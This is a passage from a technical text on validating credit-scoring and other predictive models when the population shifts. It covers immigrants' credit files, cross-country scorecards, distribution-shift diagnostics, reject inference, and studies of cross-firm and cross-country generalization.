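Much of the apparent conflict with the Federal Reserve's work comes from the choice of comparison group. In the 2010 model, recent immigrants had an average rank of 43.8, below the 50.2 of people born in the United States. But the native-born group includes many older people, and people aged 62 or over averaged 67.7, compared with 40.3 for people in their thirties and 47.9 for those in their forties. Recent immigrants, all of whom were at least 30, therefore ranked low compared with the whole population but not especially low for their age.

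Immigrants' credit scores can also be higher than their neighbours' and still be too low. Suppose a model predicts that 12% of non-immigrants and 8% of immigrants of a certain age will default, and the true rates are 12% and 5%. The immigrants rightly have better scores, but the model still overstates their risk. Cookson and colleagues found that immigrants had higher scores and persistently lower delinquency rates, which one would expect whether or not the scores fully reflected their lower risk. Finding out requires comparing the default rates of immigrants and non-immigrants with equal scores, as the Federal Reserve did.

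The two findings can therefore both hold, but neither confirms the other. They concern different people. The older finding covers people aged at least 30 in June 2003, who were born no later than 1973, while the newer sample starts with people born in 1975. The newer sample also leaves out anyone who arrived after their twenties, for whom the mismatch between age and length of credit file is greatest. Scoring models may have changed too. The 2007 result is good evidence that this kind of error can occur, but weak evidence of how large it is in the scores lenders buy today.

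The newer study also found that immigrants obtained credit cards fairly quickly, but their credit limits took up to a decade to catch up. By age 37, they were 13 percentage points less likely than non-immigrants ever to have had a car loan and 7 points less likely to have had a mortgage. To separate the effect of time in the country from other differences, Cookson and colleagues compared immigrants of the same age who had arrived one year apart. More than ten years afterwards, the later arrivals were still less likely to have a car loan or mortgage.

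Lower demand does not seem to explain most of this. Immigrants applied for more credit in their twenties than non-immigrants did, and in a separate national survey they did not express more dislike of debt in general. They were more negative about borrowing for a car, so preference may explain part of the gap in car loans. Departures from the country do not explain the results either.

Average card limits at a given age need careful reading because they combine immigrants who arrived at different times. At 30, one immigrant in the sample may have been in the country for nine years and another for one. Cookson and colleagues report average total limits at that age of $11,193 for immigrants and $11,733 for non-immigrants. It is surprising that these are so close, since immigrants' scores averaged 35 points higher. One explanation is that lenders consider the length of the credit record separately,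 in addition to its effect on the score. By 40, immigrants had the higher average limit, at $28,158 compared with $22,477.

If so, correcting the score would solve only part of the problem. Lenders also apply cut-offs, limits and other rules on top of the score when they decide on a loan, and each may add its own penalty for a short file. The penalties can also reinforce one another. If a lender starts an immigrant on a low limit, they get fewer points on a scorecard that rewards high limits, and the lower score then affects their next application.

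### Bringing a credit history from abroad

Many immigrants have a credit history in another country, but Cookson and colleagues note that US credit bureaus and lenders generally cannot see it. The Federal Reserve suggested that adding such histories to US files, along with rent and other regular bills, could give a fuller picture of recent immigrants, but it had not tested this.

The published weights can be used to estimate how counting accounts from abroad would change an immigrant's predicted risk. For example, an immigrant whose three US accounts average six months old might receive 0.00 points for account age and have a predicted risk of 19%. If they also had two twelve-year-old accounts at home, the average age of all five would be (3 × 6 + 2 × 144) / 5 ≈ 61 months, which earns 1.15 points. Their predicted risk would fall to about 7%, and a lender with a 10% cut-off would now approve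 the loan.

That answer is correct only if a year of credit history abroad is as informative as a year in the United States. The weight of 1.15 comes from people whose accounts were all American. The applicant's home country may have different rules about which debts are reported to a credit bureau and how late a payment must be to count. If its bureau records only missed payments, a customer who has always paid on time may have no accounts on file and gain nothing from the import. If it deletes missed payments sooner than US bureaus do, a poor record may look clean. The problems of recording and definition described in the previous section can therefore occur within a single applicant's file.

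Reusing the applicant's foreign score is no easier, even when the same company, such as the US firm FICO, sells scores in both countries. A developer ties its scoring scale to default rates among a particular set of borrowers, so the same score may mean a different risk in each country. The lender would need to know the default rate for that score in each country, and whether borrowers still default at the same rate after they move.

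A lender could test foreign credit histories before relying on them. It could obtain the histories of immigrants it has already lent to, calculate each person's score with and without the foreign accounts, and see which set of scores better matches their repayments. The test should not be limited to borrowers who choose to share their histories, since people with good records have more reason to do so. If only people with good records took part, the test would show how well a good foreign record predicts repayment, but not how to interpret a missing one.

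### One scorecard in several countries

A lender with repayment records from several countries can pool them to build one generic scorecard, or build a national scorecard for each country. The generic scorecard can lose accuracy because it gives an input the same weight everywhere, although the input may matter more in one country than in another, and because it has to leave out any information that only some of the countries record.

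The lender can measure the two losses separately by building two national scorecards, one limited to the shared inputs and one that uses everything the country records. Suppose that in one country the generic scorecard has an AUC of 0.735, the limited national scorecard 0.739 and the full one 0.779. National weights would add only 0.004, and the extra national data a further 0.040. The lender would gain far more from collecting the missing inputs in its other countries than from adjusting the weights.

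The loss from shared weights can be this small because of the *flat maximum effect*. Near the best set of weights, performance hardly changes as the weights change, so many different scorecards do almost equally well.

A model with two inputs shows how this works. Suppose the inputs are unrelated to each other and each follows a bell curve, with the same spread among good and bad borrowers. Suppose also that the best scorecard for a country weights them 3 to 2 and has an AUC of 0.739. If θ is the angle between the best weights and the weights that the lender actually uses, then

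AUC = Φ(0.64 × cos θ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and 0.64 is the value that gives 0.739 when the weights are perfect. Now let a generic scorecard weight the inputs equally. Then cos θ = (3 × 1 + 2 × 1) / (√13 × √2) = 0.98, and the AUC is 0.735. The relative weight of the two inputs is wrong by a third, but the AUC falls by only 0.004. For small angles, cos θ is about 1 − θ²/2, so the loss grows with the square of the error and a small error costs very little.

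Lending decisions are more sensitive than AUC. If the lender approves the better half of applicants, the two scorecards disagree about roughly θ/π of all applicants, which is 6% here. Half of those affected gain a loan and half lose one. The example is far simpler than a real scorecard, but it shows that a negligible change in AUC can easily accompany a noticeable number of changed decisions.

Similar AUCs do not show that the inputs have the same relation to default in every country, because a generic scorecard would perform well even if the best weights differed moderately between countries. It would perform much worse if they differed greatly. If the second input had the opposite effect in the new country, and a lender used weights of 3 and 2 when the best weights were 3 and −2, cos θ would be only 5/13 and the AUC would fall to 0.60.

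Similar AUCs in two countries would not show that the predicted risks are right. If borrowers in the first country default at twice the rate of those in the second, a shared scorecard could rank borrowers well in both and still predict too little risk in the first and too much in the second.

### What a pooled scorecard leaves untested

A generic scorecard is trained on borrowers from every country in the pool. Its results in those countries show how much accuracy a lender loses by using one model for several countries where it already has data. They do not show how well the scorecard would work for a lender entering a new country, because that lender has no repayment records from there to add to the pool.

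With the same kind of data from three countries, researchers could run a direct test. They could build a scorecard on two of the countries, apply it unchanged to the third, and compare its AUC with that of the third country's own scorecard, then repeat this with each of the other countries held out. They would also need to compare predicted and actual default rates. A good result from three similar neighbouring countries would still give little reassurance to a lender entering a country with different credit laws or a much younger credit bureau.

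The Federal Reserve's work includes a partial substitute for a cross-country test, using groups within one country. Staff refitted their model using only non-Hispanic white borrowers and used it to score everyone. In the 2010 version, the average ranks of Black, Hispanic and Asian people each moved by less than 0.2 points compared with the model built on the whole population. These small changes are less surprising because non-Hispanic white people made up nearly two-thirds of those with scores and had largely shaped the original model too. Group averages can also stay the same while individual scores change.

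With the original model, Black borrowers fell seriously behind more often than their scores implied, and Asian borrowers less often. The Federal Reserve found these errors virtually unchanged in the model built only on white borrowers. Including a group in the training data therefore hardly changed its scores. It did not make the predictions right for that group, because the files lacked whatever caused the differences in repayment, which might include wealth or experience of unemployment. A lender that pools data from several countries may have the same problem, so it needs to check the predicted risk in each country separately.

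## What can be checked before outcomes from the new population exist

A lender entering a new country receives applications at once but may wait a year or more to learn who repays. In the meantime, it can compare the new applicants with past ones, estimate the model's performance from old repayment records, and calculate how bad that performance could be. None of these checks can distinguish target A, where 20% of movers default, from target B, where 5% do, because movers make up 60% of applicants in both. The conclusions the lender can draw therefore depend on its assumptions about the new population.

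### Comparing the inputs

Lenders commonly start with the *population stability index*. An analyst divides an input into groups, such as income bands, and adds up one term for each group:

index = Σ (t − s) · ln(t / s)

Here t is the group's share of the target and s is its share of the source. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) gives the usual rule of thumb, which treats a value below 0.1 as no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 as a small change and anything higher as a substantial one. For both A and B, the index is (0.6 − 0.2) · ln(0.6 / 0.2) + (0.4 − 0.8) · ln(0.4 / 0.8) = 0.72, nearly three times the 0.25 threshold for a substantial change. The table adds three other cities.

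| New city | Recorded as movers | Index | What the lender's rule gets wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target A | 60% | 0.72 | Nothing |
| Target B | 60% | 0.72 | Refuses movers, who default at only 5% |
| Target A, with half of all moves unrecorded | 30% | 0.05 | Approves a group that defaults at 11.4% |
| Default rate doubled by label shift | 23% | 0.004 | Approves non-movers, who default at just over 10% |
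| Same applicants as the source, but movers default at 5% | 20% | 0 | Refuses movers, who default at only 5% |

The index is highest in A, where the rule works perfectly, and in B, where it does not. It raises no alarm in the last three cities, although the rule makes a mistake in each. The last city has a pure concept shift, with no change in P(X). *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* (2026) proves that no statistic calculated from the inputs can detect such a shift better than chance.

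The customary alarm levels also ignore sample size. With 100 applications in ten equal groups, random variation alone would push the index above 0.1 about a third of the time. If a group exists in only one of the two populations, the index is infinite, however small the group. In large samples, ordinary significance tests can detect differences too small to matter. Du Pisanie and colleagues give the example of a scorecard developed on 100,000 customers, half of them men. If 50.5% of the next 100,000 are men, a standard test rejects the hypothesis that nothing has changed, with a p-value of 0.15%.

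The index can be 0 for every input even if the new country has combinations of inputs that were rare at home, such as older people with short credit files. An analyst can catch this with a *two-sample classifier*, a model trained to predict which population a record came from. If it does no better than chance on records it has not seen, the analyst has found no difference in the inputs. In the lender's example, with equal numbers from each population, the best classifier assigns movers to the target and everyone else to the source, and is right 70% of the time.

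A classifier can also pick out the applicants who least resemble anyone in the source, for whom the model has to extrapolate. But someone still has to work out what changed after a shift is detected, as Kulinski and Inouye (2023) point out in *Towards Explaining Distribution Shifts*. Du Pisanie and colleagues describe a scorecard that treats more than two recent credit enquiries as a sign of risk. If a new lender checks everyone's file for a marketing campaign, every file gains an enquiry. This shift in the inputs worsens the scores even though nobody has become a riskier borrower.

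### Reweighting the source data

Comparing inputs does not show how much a change matters to the model. *Importance weighting* tries to estimate that by making the source data resemble the target. Each source record receives the weight

w(x) = Pₜ(x) / Pₛ(x)

which is how much more common its inputs are in the target. In the lender's example, movers get a weight of 0.6 / 0.2 = 3 and the others 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5. The weighted default rate is 0.2 × 3 × 20% + 0.8 × 0.5 × 5% = 14%. The lender can estimate any other measure in the same way, such as the error rate or the share of approved applicants who default.

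With many inputs, few source records match any target record exactly, so analysts usually get the weights from a classifier trained to tell source records from target records. When the two samples are the same size, a record that the classifier gives a probability p of coming from the target has a weight of p / (1 − p). The best classifier for the lender's data gives movers p = 0.75, so their weight is again 0.75 / 0.25 = 3.

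Weighting makes the estimate less precise, because a few records can carry most of the weight. The *effective sample size* measures this loss:

effective sample size = (Σw)² / Σw²

For the lender, the average weight is 1 and the average squared weight is 0.2 × 9 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 2, so 1,000 source records are worth about 500. If only 1% of source applicants had moved, each mover would have a weight of 60, and 1,000 records would be worth about 28 because ten movers would carry 60% of the total weight. If no source applicant had moved, weighting could not make up for the missing records.

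An importance-weighted estimate can be wrong even when the effective sample size is large, because the weighting assumes covariate shift. That assumption holds in A, where the estimate of 14% is exact, but not in B, where the estimate is nine points too high.

Amoukou, Albini and colleagues (*Entropic Projection Alignment*, 2026) measured how much this assumption matters on tabular data. They constructed 292 shifts from data on income, health and home-equity credit by splitting each dataset on one input at a time. For each shift, they estimated the average gap between a model's predicted probability and the actual outcome in the target. Estimates using weights from a two-sample classifier were off by 1.5 to 2.8 points on average, depending on how harmful the shift was. In a second set of tests, they also set the outcome's frequency to 20% in the source and 50% in the target, and the same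 method was off by 10 to 25 points.

Amoukou and colleagues propose choosing weights that make the source data match the target on the distribution of each input and of the model's predictions, while keeping the weights as even as possible. The resulting estimates were off by about 1 point in the first tests and 3 to 6 in the second. On census data from different US states and years, where the model's error had risen by 24 to 34 points, they were off by 5.5 points, compared with 17 for the classifier weights. Amoukou and colleagues were testing their own method, so independent tests might be less favourable. The method would not help with targets A and B, because with a single yes-or-no input, matching the share of movers produces the same weights of 3 and 0.5, and the same 14%. Amoukou and colleagues also say that no reweighting method can be expected to work if source and target are incompatible.

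Even under covariate shift, classifier weights detected only 76% of the shifts that increased the model's error, and they gave false alarms in 17% of the cases where the error had not increased. The new method detected a similar share of the harmful shifts and gave false alarms in 6% of those cases where the error had not increased.

A change in record-keeping can make importance weighting worse than doing nothing. In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) tested a model that predicts which customers of a music service will cancel. They lowered customers' recorded activity in two ways. One was to include more people who rarely used the service, which imitated a change in behaviour. The other was to set the activity of a random half of the customers to zero, which imitated a failed link between databases. They estimated the model's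 F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines how many cancellations the model catches with how often its warnings are right.

| What changed | Assume no change in F1 | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Recording | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

The figures are average errors in the estimated F1 score. *Explanatory Model Monitoring to Understand the Effects of Feature Shifts on Performance* (2024) also uses optimal transport, which pairs each new record with a source record and assumes that the recorded inputs changed but the outcome did not. Each method worked when its assumption held, but did worse than assuming no change when the assumption was wrong. When both kinds of change happened at once, assuming no change gave smaller errors than either method. It is not possible to tell from the inputs alone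 which row applies.

Knowing how the new data were recorded can help the lender check its rule before outcomes exist. Leest and colleagues recommend reproducing a known recording fault in the source data, which include outcomes. Suppose the lender learns that the registry in its new city misses half of all moves. Since 30% of applicants appear to have moved, the true share is about 60%. The lender can reweight its source records to 60% movers, relabel a random half of those movers as non-movers, and apply its rule to the resulting records. Among the people now recorded as non-movers, 11.4% default, which is correct for target A. Importance weighting on the faulty records would have estimated the overall default rate at 9.5% instead of 14%. But the simulation still assumes that movers default at the same rate as at home, so it would be wrong for target B.

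### Using the model's confidence

A classifier's average confidence in its predictions is an estimate of its accuracy. The lender's model predicts that every applicant will repay, with 80% confidence for movers and 95% for the others. Its average confidence in the new city is 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 95% = 86%. That estimate is correct in A, where 86% of applicants would repay, but too low in B, where 95% would.

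Average confidence is misleading if the model was already overconfident in the source. The *difference of confidence* method, one of several that *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) compares, corrects for this:

estimated target error = source error + (average doubt in target − average doubt in source)

Doubt here means 1 minus the model's confidence. Suppose a model's average doubt was 8% in the source and it was wrong 10% of the time. If its average doubt rises to 14% in the target, the method adds the 6-point increase to the 10% error rate and estimates an error of 16%. Garg and colleagues, whose proof about unlabelled data was described earlier, use a confidence threshold instead. They set it so that the share of source cases above it equals the model's source accuracy. If the model is 90% accurate, 90% of source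 cases are above the threshold. The share of target cases above the same threshold is their estimate of target accuracy.

These corrections assume that confidence falls along with accuracy. *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy* (2026) tested image classifiers on unfamiliar subtypes of familiar classes, such as a new breed of dog. Accuracy fell by 29 to 40 points on three datasets and by 7 to 13 on a fourth, while confidence fell by only 2 to 16 points across all four. On the three datasets with the larger drops, an estimate based on the fall in confidence would have missed at least 13 points of the drop in accuracy. Confidence also became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Recalibration cannot fix this because it changes the confidence values but not their order.

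The same thing can happen in lending. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026), a paper on risk decisions whose outcomes arrive late, warns that when P(Y | X) changes, a model's confidence scores may stay high even though its predictions have become wrong. In target B, the lender's model would give its predictions about movers the same confidence as it did in the training population.

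Choosing among several models may be easier than estimating how well any of them will perform. *Label-Free Foundational Model Selection for Medical Image Classification under Distribution Shift* (2026) ranked six chest X-ray models for use at a different hospital without using that hospital's diagnoses. At best, the rank correlation between this ranking and the models' true performance was 0.943, which for six models means that only two neighbours in the ranking had swapped places. A hospital could use such a ranking to decide which model to try first, but it still wouldn't know whether the best one was good enough.

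Disagreement between two models sets a minimum for their average error, whatever the shift. If they predict different outcomes for 10% of applicants, at least one of them must be wrong about each of those applicants, so their average error is at least 5%. It may be higher, since both models may be wrong where they agree.

### The accuracy line

If models that do better in the source reliably do better in the target, a developer can choose between them using source data alone. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found this pattern in image recognition. They trained thousands of models and plotted each one's target accuracy against its source accuracy, on a scale that stretches differences near 0% and 100%. In many cases the points fell almost exactly on a straight line. For 162 models that classified satellite images, source accuracy accounted for 98% of the variation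 in target accuracy.

The line generally lies below the line of equal accuracy on the two populations, so models lose accuracy on the target population even when their ranking stays the same. The size of the loss depends on the shift, and measuring it requires target outcomes for at least some models. A lender with only applications from the target population could use the pattern to choose between models, but not to estimate how accurate they would be there.

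The linear relationship between source and target accuracy does not always hold. Miller and colleagues trained models to find tumours in tissue images and tested them on images from a new hospital, which differed mainly in how staff stained and scanned the tissue. Among models with 95% accuracy in the source, accuracy in the target ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%. The spread remained when the researchers averaged the results for each type of model over ten training runs, so chance differences between runs do not fully explain it.

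Models with higher accuracy on the source population can have lower accuracy on the target population. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, trained over 400 satellite-image models after corrupting many of the labels and adding a misleading link between region and label. Among models that fitted every training case, including the mislabelled ones, higher source accuracy went with lower target accuracy. A model has to use irrelevant details to memorise a wrong label, and it then errs when those details change. In their simulations, more training data increased source accuracy but reduced target accuracy. When the researchers stopped training early or limited the model so that it did not fit every case, higher source accuracy again went with higher target accuracy, though the relation was weaker than with clean labels. An ordinary scorecard has too few weights to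 memorise its training data, so this reversal is a greater concern for large neural networks.

*Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2023) reports a correlation of 0.81 between source and target accuracy across 15 tasks and 19 types of model, using tables of data like a lender's. Some of that correlation must come from differences between tasks, since a task that is easy in one population is often easy in the other, so it is weaker evidence for choosing between two models for the same task. The four tasks that departed most from this pattern, including one on home-equity loans, had the largest changes in outcome rate. Source accuracy and the change in outcome rate together explained 99% of the variation in target accuracy, but a lender without outcomes from the new population does not know that change.

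Sanyal and colleagues cite work by Baek and colleagues that found a similar line for agreement between pairs of neural networks. Measuring agreement doesn't require outcomes, so a developer can fit this line to unlabelled data and use it to estimate target accuracy, assuming that accuracy follows the same line. That assumption is least safe when the linear relationship for accuracy fails, and the developer has no target outcomes to check for this.

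### A limit on the error, with one unknown part

Instead of estimating the target error, one can try to put an upper limit on it. The best-known limit goes back to Ben-David and colleagues in 2006:

target error ≤ source error + ½d + λ

The *divergence* d measures how far apart the source and target inputs are for the kind of rule in use. ½d is the largest difference, over all pairs of such rules, between how often the two rules disagree in the source and how often they disagree in the target. λ is the lowest sum of source error and target error that any single rule of that kind can achieve.

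The proof compares the lender's rule with the best single rule, h\*. In the target, the lender's rule can be wrong only where h\* is wrong or where the two rules disagree. They disagree in the target at most ½d more often than in the source. In the source, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. Adding these errors and the ½d gives the limit.

For the lender, an error is refusing someone who would have repaid or lending to someone who defaults. Of 100 source applicants, the rule refuses 16 movers who would have repaid and accepts 4 people who default, so its error is 20%. The rules "refuse movers" and "accept everyone" disagree about 20% of applicants in the source and 60% in the target, so ½d is the difference, 40%. Accepting everyone is the best single rule under this count, and it is wrong for 8% of people in the source and for 14% in A or 5% in B.

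| | Source error | ½d | λ | Limit | Actual target error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target A | 20% | 40% | 22% | 82% | 50% |
| Target B | 20% | 40% | 13% | 73% | 59% |

The limit holds in both cities but is too loose to support a decision. The lender can calculate the source error and ½d from data it already has. It cannot calculate λ, because λ includes the best rule's error in the target. The two cities have different values of λ even though their applications are identical. Researchers who use the limit usually assume that λ is small, but a small λ means only that some rule works well in both populations, and that rule may not be the lender's. Here λ is smaller in B, even though the lender's rule is wrong about movers there.

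*General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2025) argues that earlier bounds are loose and impossible to estimate, and proposes one that measures the change in P(Y | X) directly. Measuring this change requires outcomes from both populations, so a lender cannot do it before its first loans to the new population mature.

The lender can assume a maximum size for the shift and calculate the worst result within it. *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift* (Chen, Raab and colleagues, 2022) does this for differences in how a model treats groups of people. A simpler method is to calculate how large a change would reverse a decision. Refusing movers remains right unless their default rate falls from 20% to below 10%, and accepting the others remains right unless theirs rises from 5% to above 10%.

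Outside information may show whether changes of that size are plausible. If other lenders in the city reported that about 5% of comparable applicants default, target A would be impossible, since movers alone would bring its default rate to 12%. A reported rate of 14% would be less informative, because it would fit target A but also a city where movers and non-movers both default at 14% and the lender should refuse everyone.

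## Testing the model on outcomes from the new population

Once some borrowers in the new city have had time to repay or default, the lender can check its rule against what they did, which requires fewer assumptions about the shift. This is called external validation, and the lender should decide how to do it before anyone looks at the outcomes.

### How to run the test

1. Freeze the model. This covers the weights, the cut-off, and steps such as filling in missing values or converting currencies. If an analyst changes any of them after seeing the outcomes, the changed rule needs a test on new people.
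2. Sample the people to whom the rule will apply, for example everyone who applies over six months. Existing customers are a poor substitute, because they leave out applicants the lender used to refuse.
3. Fix the outcome definition. If the model predicts a payment 90 days late within 18 months, the test should use that definition and wait the full 18 months. After only six months fewer people will have defaulted, and the model will seem to overestimate risk.
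4. Report the AUC, the calibration, and the errors at the cut-off in use, for the whole sample and for each important subgroup.

Analysts usually summarise calibration with two numbers from this equation:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + b · ln(q / (1 − q))

Here q is the predicted risk and p is the risk that fits the observed outcomes. Correct predictions give a = 0 and b = 1. The *calibration slope*, b, is below 1 if the predicted risks are too far apart. Analysts usually estimate the *calibration intercept*, a, with b held at 1. The intercept is then above 0 if the predictions are too low overall and below 0 if they are too high.

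The table gives the results for the lender's rule, which refuses anyone who has moved house, in four versions of the new city.

| New city | AUC | Intercept | Slope | Default rate, approved | Default rate, refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target A | 0.65 | 0 | 1 | 5% | 20% |
| Target B | 0.50 | −1.16 | 0 | 5% | 5% |
| 60% moved, everyone defaults at 14% | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 14% | 14% |
| Default rate doubled by label shift | 0.66 | 0.78 | 1 | 10% | 35% |

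No single column is enough to judge the model. In the third city the intercept is perfect because the errors for movers and for everyone else cancel out, yet the rule approves people whose risk is above its 10% cut-off. Subgroup results can reveal errors that cancel in the total. In the fourth city the AUC and slope look fine, but the odds of default are 2.2 times (e⁰·⁷⁸) what the model predicts.

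The test also needs enough people. If 400 borrowers have a default rate of 10%, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.1 × 0.9 / 400) = 0.029

or about 3 points, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 13%. A model that predicted an average risk of 8% might be right or might be well short. Halving the margin takes four times as many people, and for a subgroup of 100 the margin is about 6 points. AUC is less certain still, because it depends heavily on the number of defaulters, and here there are only 40. By a standard approximation, an AUC of 0.70 in this sample would have a 95% interval from about 0.61 to 0.79.

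### Refused applicants have no outcomes

A lender normally cannot fill in the last column of the table, because nobody finds out whether a refused applicant would have repaid. Suppose a lender approves 60% of applicants and 8% of those default. The known defaulters make up 0.6 × 8% = 4.8% of all applicants. The other 40% could all have repaid or all have defaulted, so the default rate among all applicants could be anywhere from 4.8% to 44.8%. Collecting more outcomes from approved applicants does not narrow this range.

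Assumptions can narrow the range of possible overall rates. If refused applicants are at least as risky as approved ones, the overall rate is at least 8%. If they are at most three times as risky, the overall rate is at most 4.8% + 0.4 × 24% = 14.4%. The lender would need evidence from elsewhere to support both assumptions.

Outcomes from approved applicants alone can make a failed rule look successful. In target B, the lender's rule approves only people who have not moved, and 5% of them default, as predicted. The lender would see the same 5% in target A and could conclude that the rule works in both cities, although in B the rule turns away 60% of applicants for no good reason. The AUC among approved applicants would not reveal the problem either, because they all have the same predicted risk, so it is 0.5 in both cities.

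### Estimating the missing outcomes

Credit analysts call the usual remedies *reject inference*. One method gives approved borrowers extra weight so that they also represent refused applicants with the same recorded inputs. If the lender approved three in four applicants with a given set of inputs, each approved borrower in that group counts as 1.33 people. Like importance weighting, this method needs existing records to reweight, so it fails if the lender refused every mover.

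Reweighting also assumes that approved and refused applicants with the same inputs would default equally often. Suppose 1,000 applicants have the same inputs, and loan officers approve 600 of them after an interview. If 8% of the 600 default, reweighting gives a default rate of 8% for all 1,000. But if the officers noticed real signs of trouble in the other 400, and 20% of those would have defaulted, the true rate is 0.6 × 8% + 0.4 × 20% = 12.8%. The lender's data would be the same whether 8% or 20% of the 400 would have defaulted, because they never received loans.

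Another method predicts the refused applicants' risk from a model of the approved ones and then raises it by some factor. A factor of 2.5 would give the right answer here, but the analyst can't determine that from approved borrowers' outcomes. In 1979 the economist James Heckman published a more elaborate method that models selection and outcome together and allows their unrecorded causes to be correlated. It works best with a variable that affects approval but not repayment, such as the strictness of whichever officer handled the file. Without one, the answer depends heavily on the assumed shape of the statistical distributions.

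A lender can also look up how refused applicants repaid loans from other lenders. This provides real evidence, but only about applicants whom another lender approved, perhaps on different terms.

Whichever method it uses, the lender should not treat the estimates as observed outcomes when it validates the model. If the model's own predictions stand in for missing outcomes, the test partly compares the model with itself.

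### Approving a small random sample

The lender can replace most of these assumptions with data by approving a random sample of the applicants its rule would refuse. Suppose 10,000 people apply, the rule refuses 4,000, and the lender picks 200 of the 4,000 at random and lends to them. If 40 of them default, the estimated default rate among refused applicants is 20%, give or take about 5.5 points. By counting each of the 200 as 20 refused applicants, the lender can also estimate the AUC and calibration for everyone who applied. If 8% of the approved applicants default, the estimated default rate for all applicants is 12.8%, give or take about 2 points, whereas without the random sample it could be anywhere from 4.8% to 44.8%.

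In this example, the test leads to 40 defaults, compared with 16 on the same number of ordinary loans. Defaults lose the lender money and damage the borrowers' credit records. Smaller loans would limit the harm, but they may also be easier to repay, so the test could understate the risk of a full loan. The lender must also choose the 200 at random. If it approves only applicants who just missed the cut-off, it won't learn how the rest would repay.

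### A good result at home can mean very little

Employers face the same problem, since they never see how a rejected candidate would have done. *Learning about Markets from Models* (Alidaee, Khanna and Koning, 2026) uses data that avoid part of this problem, from a hiring platform in Mexico that gives job applicants a 42-question personality test. Before a firm began screening applicants with the test, its new workers took it, and the firm recorded who was still employed after 90 days. The test had therefore not removed anyone from the data, though the firms' ordinary hiring process had.

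Alidaee and colleagues trained a separate random forest for each of three firms: a consumer-goods company, a chain of coffee shops and a chain of clothing and textile stores. The data covered 8,119 workers. In cross-validation, which repeatedly holds out part of a firm's own data, the three models had AUCs of 0.855, 0.891 and 0.914. They then applied each model to the workers of the other two firms. The six resulting AUCs ranged from 0.473 to 0.514. Five were statistically indistinguishable from chance, and the sixth was slightly worse.

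The workers at the coffee and clothing chains were much alike. Their average ages were 25 and 24, 54% and 59% were women, and about nine in ten at each chain had finished high school. They answered the same questions in the same country, and the outcome was defined the same way, but neither chain's model worked at the other. A plausible reason is that staying in a job depends on the work, the pay and the manager, none of which the questionnaire records.

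Chance differences between samples do not explain the failure. Alidaee and colleagues randomly shuffled the workers among the three firms and retrained the models 500 times. Models trained on these mixed groups ranked a common pool of applicants somewhat alike, with an average correlation of 0.255. The models trained on the real firms had an average correlation of −0.084, lower than in any of the 500 shuffles.

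The high AUCs within the same firm are harder to interpret. Logistic regression, which adds up the effects of the inputs, reached only 0.53 to 0.58 on the same data, so the forests must have relied on complicated combinations of answers. When two forests were trained on separate halves of one firm's workers, their predictions were only moderately correlated, with rank correlations of 0.38 to 0.45. Cross-validation also split the workers without regard to where or when the firm hired them. If people hired together tended to answer alike and leave together, a forest could score well by identifying the group, and would then fail on the firm's next intake too. Testing the forests on workers the same firm hired later would show how close the AUC stays to 0.9.

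The loss was smaller in a study of health data. In *Few-shot Cross-country Generalization of Tabular Machine Learning and Foundation Models*, Brima, Atemkeng and colleagues (2026) predicted anaemia in 68,856 children aged 6 to 59 months from national surveys in 16 countries. The surveys use standard questionnaires, and the inputs included the child's age and height, the household's wealth, the mother's education and the altitude. The researchers tested four kinds of model within each country by cross-validation, then trained each kind on 15 countries and tested it on the sixteenth. The table shows their results averaged over the 16 countries.

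| Model | AUC, trained in the same country | AUC, trained on the other 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.664 | 0.633 |
| LightGBM (decision trees) | 0.665 | 0.621 |
| XGBoost (decision trees) | 0.673 | 0.626 |
| TabPFN (neural network pre-trained on artificial tables) | 0.685 | 0.630 |

The models trained abroad did worse although they had about 19 times as many children to learn from. TabPFN was the best model at home, but its performance also dropped the most abroad, where it was no better than logistic regression. The differences between models in the last column are too small to rank them, but they suggest that a developer who picks the most accurate model at home may gain nothing from that choice in a new country.

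Brima and colleagues conclude that the target country matters more than the type of model, which is true on average but has large exceptions. In Bolivia, logistic regression fell from 0.677 to 0.495, which is no better than chance, while the two tree models stayed at about 0.65. In Ghana, logistic regression hardly changed, at 0.668, but LightGBM fell from 0.663 to 0.569.

Altitude may explain the Bolivian result, though the study did not test this. Doctors adjust the definition of anaemia for altitude, and much of Bolivia lies higher than most places in the other surveys. The models therefore had to extrapolate, which linear models and trees do differently.

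Its results are also better evidence of how well the model ranks children than of how accurately it predicts their risk, because the researchers checked calibration only within countries. Missing outcomes are a problem here too, because 80,493 of the 152,230 children in the original files had no recorded anaemia status. Brima and colleagues warn that the children with a blood measurement may not be typical of the rest.

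### Direction matters, and averages can hide a failure

A model that works when taken from one country to another may fail in the opposite direction. Brima and colleagues also trained models on one country at a time and tested them on each of the other 15, which gives 16 × 15 = 240 ordered pairs for each type of model. Most AUCs were between 0.55 and 0.72, but some logistic regressions fell to about 0.40, so they ranked pairs of children incorrectly more often than correctly.

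Models trained in Ghana, Guatemala, Haiti or Bolivia generally did better in other countries than models trained in Armenia or Jordan. Yet models trained and tested in Armenia had some of the highest AUCs in the study, from 0.72 to 0.76. Armenia also had the fewest children, 1,313, but sample size cannot fully explain the pattern, because Bolivia was a good source with only 2,233 children and Jordan was a poor one with 4,209. Brima and colleagues suggest that training in a country where anaemia has many different causes helps a model work elsewhere. If so, a lender's scorecard from one country may fail in a second even if the second country's scorecard works in the first.

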